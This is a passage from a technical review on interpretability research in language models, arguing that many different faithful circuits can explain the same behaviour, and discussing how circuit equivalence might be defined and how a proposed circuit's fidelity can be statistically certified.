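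The last assumption supplies the two circuits and the assumption about the lead makes them faithful, so the theorem does little to show that such circuits exist in a real model. A separate lemma shows by counting that if there are far more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, some circuits with little overlap must produce nearly the same output. However, the proof counts whole components, and GPT-2 small has 156 of them, so there are at most $2^{156}$ circuits. If we record two names' scores on 78 prompts and distinguish only two levels of each score, there are also $2^{156}$ possible outputs, so the lemma guarantees nothing for a test set of 78 or more prompts. A version that counted individual edges would allow more prompts, but for now the experiments are much stronger evidence than the theory.

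### A lenient test lets more circuits pass

Some of these alternatives may exist only because the test is easy to pass. Chen and colleagues ran edge pruning on the indirect-object task with two objectives. The least similar pair of circuits shared 34% of their edges when circuits had to match the model's full output distribution, but 6.4% when they only had to favour the right name.

The smallest circuit in the paper shows how a lenient test can mislead. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to head 7 of layer 10 (counting from zero), and from that head to the output. Alone, it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. McDougall and colleagues had found that this head suppresses words it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, the head keeps the input that determines what it reads but loses the two that determine where it attends, so it should attend to all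 positions about equally. It would then suppress the repeated name twice and the other name once, so the right name would score higher. This explanation is inferred, but if it is correct, the circuit uses a shortcut rather than the procedure Wang and colleagues traced in the full model.

The threshold matters too. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer for 28 of 32 questions, whereas patching 12 random neurons never did.

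Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subsets that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer. Among the questions where the full group worked, this happened for 3 of 10 with Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 with Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 with Gemma-3-1B.

Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident. They appeared in 13 of 15 questions where the right answer had a small lead and in 4 of 13 where it had a large one. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data and calls this result exploratory, but it is plausible. If the neurons' effects are additive, two separate subsets can each overcome the lead only if the whole group shifts the scores by more than twice the lead. The median shift was 1.5 to 1.9 times the lead, depending on the model.

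Yavuz's subsets are alternative ways to change an answer, not to produce it. They resemble blocking sets, and the AND gate shows that separate blocking sets do not imply separate faithful circuits.

Yavuz also found that a group of neurons can pass common checks without carrying information specific to the question. In a smaller model answering questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, and the effect carried over to new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same across these questions. In the two-step questions, by contrast, the selected neurons had similar effects on rephrased versions of a question but much weaker effects on other questions.

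### Different edges, same mechanism?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that circuits with different edges can work the same way. They studied a task in which a model sees a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence, and must copy the next word. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

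The circuits did look specialized, in that two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands in every model (38.5% against 36.6% in the largest). To test whether the band-specific edges helped mainly on their own band, the researchers added them to the edges that all five conditions shared. The accuracy gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the remaining accuracy in every model except the smallest. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

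They also checked that their method could detect two mechanisms when two existed. They trained small transformers to use the first token to choose between two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized pair. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components. Circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their edges, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the high transfer between frequency bands much more convincing.

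Another of their tests provides weaker evidence. They swapped activations between prompts from different bands, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time. But the swaps worked best late in the network, where the activation probably already encodes the answer, so they could succeed there even if different mechanisms had produced that answer.

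The results for GPT-2 small are partly compatible with this view. Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for the indirect-object task, averaging 929 edges, that had only 11 edges in common. They treat the small intersection as evidence against a single mechanism. Yet those 11 edges alone were over 90% accurate. Despite their low overlap, the circuits may therefore share a small core that accounts for most of their performance, and differ mainly in hundreds of less important edges.

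Banning the three edges described above gives better evidence for different mechanisms. With these banned, the search found no circuit above 80% accuracy on the full task. But when the researchers separated the prompts by the order in which the two names appear, for each order they found accurate circuits that used none of the three edges. These circuits might still work in similar ways, and transfer tests like those of Bayat Makou and colleagues could help settle whether they do.

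Bayat Makou and colleagues present direct evidence that searches are unstable and circuits are interchangeable, but they similarly don't claim to have shown that the models contain several independent pathways. They studied copying because it requires the same computation for every word, so the result may not extend to tasks that a model can solve in several ways. Their circuits also treat each edge as one unit at all positions in the text, which could hide differences between positions.

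### What would an equivalence class of circuits be?

Markov-equivalent graphs are competing accounts of what causes what, and an experiment can show which is correct. If we set $Y$ in the three-variable example, only $Z$ responds in the first graph, only $X$ in the second, and both in the third. Two faithful circuits, however, can both be correct about the same network, because each is a set of components that is enough for the behaviour. Researchers therefore have to decide which differences between circuits matter. The following options and their drawbacks are partly our inferences from the results above and in earlier sections.

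| Two circuits are equivalent if | Cost of checking |
|---|---|
| They compute the same function | Two runs per tested input, but coNP-hard for every possible input |
| Matching interventions have the same effects | Up to $2^k$ combinations per input for $k$ matched components, plus the search for a match |
| They share a core and differ only in interchangeable parts | Several circuit searches, or a search for blocking sets |

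If circuits are equivalent when they compute the same function, all exactly faithful circuits belong to one class, because they all match the model. That class can be hard to describe. If a behaviour has 20 steps and either of two heads can perform each step, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, smallest circuits. Listing them all is impractical, and even counting faithful circuits is #P-complete in general. In this example, however, we can describe all the smallest circuits by listing the 20 pairs of heads and stating that each circuit contains one head from each pair.

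These pairs are the minimal blocking sets, and a list of them would be the closest counterpart to an essential graph. Every faithful circuit must include at least one member of each set, so if a set has only one member, every faithful circuit needs that component. This holds only if the faithfulness test is monotone, and accuracy with zero ablation apparently is not. In GPT-2 small, removing the three banned edges from the full model reduced accuracy to 31% on an even mix of the two name orders. Accuracy must therefore have been 31% or lower on at least one order, yet a much smaller circuit without those edges did well on that order, so adding components to that circuit must eventually break it.

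Requiring the same response to interventions is stricter. If either of two heads can supply a name, a circuit with the first head computes the same function as a circuit with the second, but we have to match the heads before we can compare interventions. With 20 matched components, researchers would have about a million combinations to test for each input, so they would have to sample them. This criterion still doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. When Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, 159 ways of matching them to the neurons passed every intervention test, including at least one for each algorithm.

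A shared core is the easiest to estimate. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. Their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten each. But majority voting can fail if there are many alternatives. If any one of three heads is enough and each appears in a third of the circuits, majority voting discards all three. Also listing the rarer edges, and which of them replace one another, would avoid this. Repeated runs also sample only the circuits that a particular search tends to find, so an edge present in every run may still be replaceable.

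### Certifying a proposed circuit

Checking whether one circuit is good enough is much easier than describing all the alternatives. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides a statistical test that works on circuits found by any method.

The researcher first chooses a distribution of prompts and interventions, and a score that ranges from 0 to 1. In the indirect-object experiment, the score measures how much of the original behaviour returns when the circuit's activations from the real prompt replace those in a run on a corrupted prompt. The researcher then tries to show that the average score exceeds a target, such as 0.90.

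The most efficient version uses imaginary bets. For each possible average $m$, it calculates

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \lambda_t (B_t - m)\bigr)$$

where $B_t$ is the score on test $t$ and $\lambda_t$ is a bet chosen from the earlier results. If $m$ is the true average, the chance that $K_n(m)$ ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the method rules out any $m$ for which it does. Researchers can check the result after every test and stop as soon as they have ruled out all averages below the target. An ordinary confidence interval with a fixed sample size would not allow this.

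Asiaee certified an average recovery of at least 0.90 for a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small after 102 samples. A more conservative version of the method needed 1,875. A circuit with only three heads reached the same target after 110 samples, so certification does not single out one circuit. The number of samples depends on the scores and the target, not on how many circuits the network could contain. Anyone who tests many candidates and reports the best must correct for the number tested, for example by dividing the 5% error probability among them.

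A certified average can hide rare failures, because a circuit that works perfectly on 95% of prompts and fails completely on the rest still has an average score of 0.95. The certificate also applies only to the chosen prompts, score and interventions. Asiaee describes the method as solving the estimation problem, not as showing that the explanation captures the right causal structure.

### Is the smallest circuit still worth finding?

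If many circuits explain the behaviour equally well, the smallest is a poor candidate for "the" mechanism. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. A small change in the data or the tolerance could change which circuit is smallest, and the smallest circuit may also be unusual, as the three-edge circuit probably is.

However, Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic view, on which an explanation needs only to help people predict or control the model. A small circuit can do this without being unique. For example, Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing brackets predicted mistakes on long lists, and that prediction would have been just as useful if another circuit were also adequate. Even when many circuits attain the minimum size, it is still a single number, and it measures how simple an explanation can be under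 a given test.

The pragmatic view is more convincing when researchers want to predict behaviour than when they want to rule something out. Even if a small circuit contains no component that represents a person's gender, another part of the model may still use gender to produce the same answer. For the same reason, researchers who want to disable a behaviour need a blocking set, and the smallest faithful circuit may not be one.
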